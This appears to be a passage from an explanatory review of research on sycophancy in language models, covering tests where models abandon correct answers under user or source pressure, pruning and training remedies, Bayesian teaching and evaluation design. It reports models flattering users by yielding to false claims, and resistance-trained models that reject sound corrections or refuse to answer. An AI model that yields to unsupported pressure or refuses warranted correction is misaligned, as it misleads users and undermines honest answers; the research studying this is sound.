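Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, always the one that another model picked as most plausible. They varied the source of the endorsement, which could be the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several sources in agreement or a lookup tool.

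The models followed false claims from every kind of source, and followed credible sources far more often than the user. The user had more influence than a friend or stranger, so the user's identity mattered somewhat. But when the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often chose the source's.

In another test, the prompt said that the source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as the figure rose, as they should. Some of those switches may have been warranted, although the new answer was wrong. Suppose a question has ten options and a mistaken source is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong ones. A source that is right 90% of the time has a 90% chance of naming a given option if that option is correct and a 1.1% chance if another one is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 81. The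 ratio is 9 for the 50% source and 2.25 for the 20% source. A model with a credence of 0.95 in its own answer and 0.02 in the source's should therefore switch for the 90% source but not for the others. Real sources probably make plausible mistakes more often than implausible ones, which would lower these ratios. We can't tell which switches were excessive from the switching rate without also knowing the model's starting credences.

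To test whether the models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that fact in a separate task.

This is good evidence against the idea that models work out whom to please each time they answer. It is weaker evidence about where the tendency came from. A model that learned to agree because raters rewarded agreement might keep agreeing out of habit when no user is present. In both conditions, the model was also told that its score depended only on being correct. Approval could explain why models learned to give users too much weight, even if they don't seek approval when they answer, so the two views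 are partly compatible.

### Less deference and less learning

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often models followed the user with how often they followed a credible source. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the added claim endorsed the right one.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 |
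| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 |

A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus far ahead. But Opus also rarely accepted help from a credible source, and it distinguished less than Sonnet did between such a source and a user's unsupported opinion. Opus may have been more confident in its first answers, which would be a good reason to change fewer of them.

Comparing a model with itself avoids that problem. The researchers added instructions against sycophancy, including one not to change an answer merely because the user pushed back. The instructions mentioned only the user, but the models also followed credible sources less often. The drop in yielding to users and the drop in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 across the four commercial models and 0.90 in two small open models, for which the researchers also tried altering the models' internal activity directly.

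*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026) reports a similar trade-off. It distinguishes yielding to unsupported pressure from revising an answer when feedback contains real evidence. Several remedies reduced yielding but also impaired evidence-based revision, even when the training aimed to improve both.

However, the trade-off may depend on how much the model can write. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when a model cannot finish its reasoning. When it has enough room, they no longer do, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Shapira and colleagues asked models only for the letter of an option, so their correlations may overstate the trade-off in ordinary conversations. Park and colleagues' retraction tests also suggest that room to reason matters, because brief reasoning helped models keep answers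 that still had support.

### Removing a thousand weights

Correlated behaviours could have separate causes inside a model. Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, setting some of their weights to zero. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it had given in to an unsupported claim or doubt from the user.

For each weight w, they estimated how much removing it would increase the loss ℓ, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the sycophantic reply:

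predicted change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means that the model probably needs the weight to produce that reply. The researchers kept the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then removed the 1,000 others with the highest scores, out of several billion. No example involved a credible source, so any effect on learning from such sources would be a side effect.

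Pruning cut the rate at which Llama gave in to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with familiar wording. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size left the rate at 57.4%. Both models kept most of their general abilities, including learning the meaning of made-up labels from examples in a prompt. But they learned less from credible sources. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

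| Model and claim | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: user endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama: credible source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen: user endorses a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen: credible source endorses the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, pruning reduced useful updating more than it reduced the deference it was meant to remove, but in Qwen it reduced deference more. How much useful updating is lost by resisting framing therefore depends on the model, even when the method is the same.

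The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the sycophancy set. A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1% of its weights with the sycophancy set. When the researchers chose the sycophancy weights again from new examples, the two sycophancy sets overlapped by 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, roughly the most one could expect from two selections for the same behaviour.

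These results show that some weights help to produce both behaviours in two small models, but not that the models evaluate users and credible sources in the same way. The shared weights might do something more basic, such as detecting that a sentence endorses one of the options. Similarly, hearing damage would make a person respond less to both liars and experts, even if she judges them differently. Most of the selected weights were not shared, and training might separate the behaviours even though pruning can't. Shapira and colleagues call for training methods that do this.

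### Did the remedies preserve useful updates?

Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy had drawbacks as well as benefits. In Llama, the gentler of their two instructions, which told the model to avoid being overly agreeable, cut the rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also cut the model's score on a test of academic knowledge from 57.0% to 35.9%. So some of the apparent resistance to users may have come with worse answers in general.

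Training a model to distrust users can have the same problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for it by having a simulated user offer the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27 to 47% of these corrections, compared with 65 to 80% for the paper's own method, SMART, which trains models on how they reason. The test is useful, but the user also added "I am not sure". A hesitant remark is weak evidence, so it isn't clear that a good reasoner should accept all of these corrections.

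In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) measure how much a model's social bias differs between positively and negatively framed questions. For example, a model might reject the stereotype that men are more rational but accept the stereotype that women are more emotional. Their method has the model consider the question in the opposite frame, write guidelines for a fair answer, and revise its first reply. Across eight models, this cut the difference between frames by 92% and overall bias by 93% on the BBQ benchmark.

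Those two figures come from ambiguous questions, where the scenario lacks the information needed to choose between two people and the correct answer is always "Unknown". A model that always said "Unknown" would score perfectly, so the figures don't measure useful updating. BBQ also includes versions of its scenarios with clues that settle the answer. Comparing accuracy on those before and after DeFrame would show whether the model still follows evidence.

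Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) measured both errors from the start in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The training data had equal numbers of cases where the model should hold its position and where it should give way. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new discussions.

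| Training | Kept a right answer under bad persuasion | Accepted a right answer under good persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept correction. It didn't make the model more resistant in these discussions, though in a separate test it cut the model's adoption of misinformation from 61% to 15%, compared with 23% after balanced training. Some of the resistance-only runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training improved both abilities, which is evidence against the idea that every gain in resistance must reduce useful updating. In the smallest model, Mistral 7B, however, balanced training raised resistance from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered acceptance from 65.6% to 59.2%.

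But the models may not have learned to judge arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analyzed the smaller Llama after balanced training and could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. It seems to have learned to choose whichever answer it already found more plausible. That works for trivia the model has partly learned, but it would work badly for a new drug trial with a surprising result, where the evidence should override the model's initial view. The scoring also rewards correct answers rather than warranted ones, so a model could raise its score by accepting a true claim supported by a bad argument.

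### Teaching a model to be uncertain

Bayesian teaching trains a model to imitate an ideal reasoner. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. The simulated user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden, but after each round the assistant sees which flight the user chose. A program that applies Bayes' rule starts by treating every set of preferences as equally likely, then rules out those that don't fit the user's choices.

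The researchers trained one copy of each model on the Bayesian program's recommendations and another on the user's actual choices. The table shows accuracy after the last round, when the program reached 81%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the user's choices | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

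The program makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right because its guesses show what a reasoner should conclude from the evidence so far. In the first round, nobody could know what the user wants, so a model trained on the right answer learns to predict something its evidence doesn't support. The improvement also carried over to recommending hotels and shopping on the web.

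This is the most direct measurement of warranted updating among these remedies. It doesn't test resistance to persuasion, because the simulated users only choose flights and say which one they prefer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, come a little closer to such a test by shuffling the order of the rounds, which shouldn't affect the conclusion. The trained Gemma's agreement with the Bayesian program was 84% in the original order and did not change significantly after shuffling.

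Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to insert a different belief about the user. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations changed to match the inserted belief with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.52 for the model trained on the users' choices. So Bayesian teaching seems to improve a model's beliefs and also make the model act on them, though the researchers don't call the result a genuine Bayesian. A natural next test would add an enthusiastic description to one of the flights without changing its details, to see whether a model that updates better also resists framing.

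### Rewarding surprising agreement

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, train models to resist users without any correct answers. They adapt the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed for surveys in 2004. The model answers a true/false question 64 times after reading a user's opinion, and each time it also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer earns

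log (share of responses giving that answer / predicted share)

plus a score for the accuracy of the prediction. If 60% of the responses are "true" and all of them predicted 50%, each "true" earns 0.18 and each "false" loses 0.22 on this part of the score. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the model, repeating the user's opinion earns less on average than giving the model's own answer, provided the group is large enough.

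On 100 test questions, training cut the share of SmolLM3-3B's answers that changed with the user's opinion from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. In three of the four other models tested, sycophancy on these questions hardly changed or fell by a statistically insignificant amount.

Their sycophancy score counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a failure, just like the reverse. It also gives a perfect result to a model that always answers "true". Two training runs did collapse onto a single answer, which the researchers noticed because accuracy had fallen to about 50%. They acknowledge that the reward favours whatever the model already believes, so it would preserve a mistaken belief. The test doesn't measure whether the trained model would still accept a sound correction.

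### Scoring both errors

An evaluation needs messages that should change a belief and messages that shouldn't. In the sleeping drug example, the experimenter could start several conversations with a model whose credence is 0.30. In one, the user insists that the drug works but gives no reason. In another, the model reads the trial result in plain prose, with the figures that give it a likelihood ratio of 3. For simplicity, the prompt also says the user knows nothing about the drug, so the user's opinion isn't evidence. The table compares two invented models.

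| | Stubborn model | Discriminating model |
|---|---|---|
| Credence after the user insists (should be 0.30) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Credence after the trial result (should be 0.56) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Unwarranted move, in log-odds | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Missing part of the warranted move, in log-odds | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The two models get the same resistance score because the user's insistence moved both by 0.09. But the stubborn model made less than half of the update that the trial warranted.

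A real test would need more kinds of message, including a report of a failed trial, an enthusiastic account of the successful one and a second copy of the original report. The experimenter should also vary which answer is correct, to catch models that always give the same answer.

Results should report the two errors separately, because an average can hide a remedy that reduces one error while increasing the other. For example, the instruction to count each source only once helped when reports were copies but hurt when they were independent. Separate scores also show which remedies avoid this tradeoff. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a rule for weighing evidence, the models relied more on the sources' track records and less on the order of the text. The test should also include people other than the user, because one training method in BASIL reduced special deference to the user partly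 by making the model defer to everyone.

Which error matters more depends on how often the model is initially right. *Room to Reconsider* recommends checking a break-even condition before calling pushback harmful. As a simple version, suppose a model gives up 10% of its right answers when a user objects and corrects 50% of its wrong ones. If it starts with 90 right answers out of 100, it loses nine and gains five. If it starts with 80, it loses eight and gains ten. So with the same two rates, objections lower accuracy on easier questions and raise it on harder ones.
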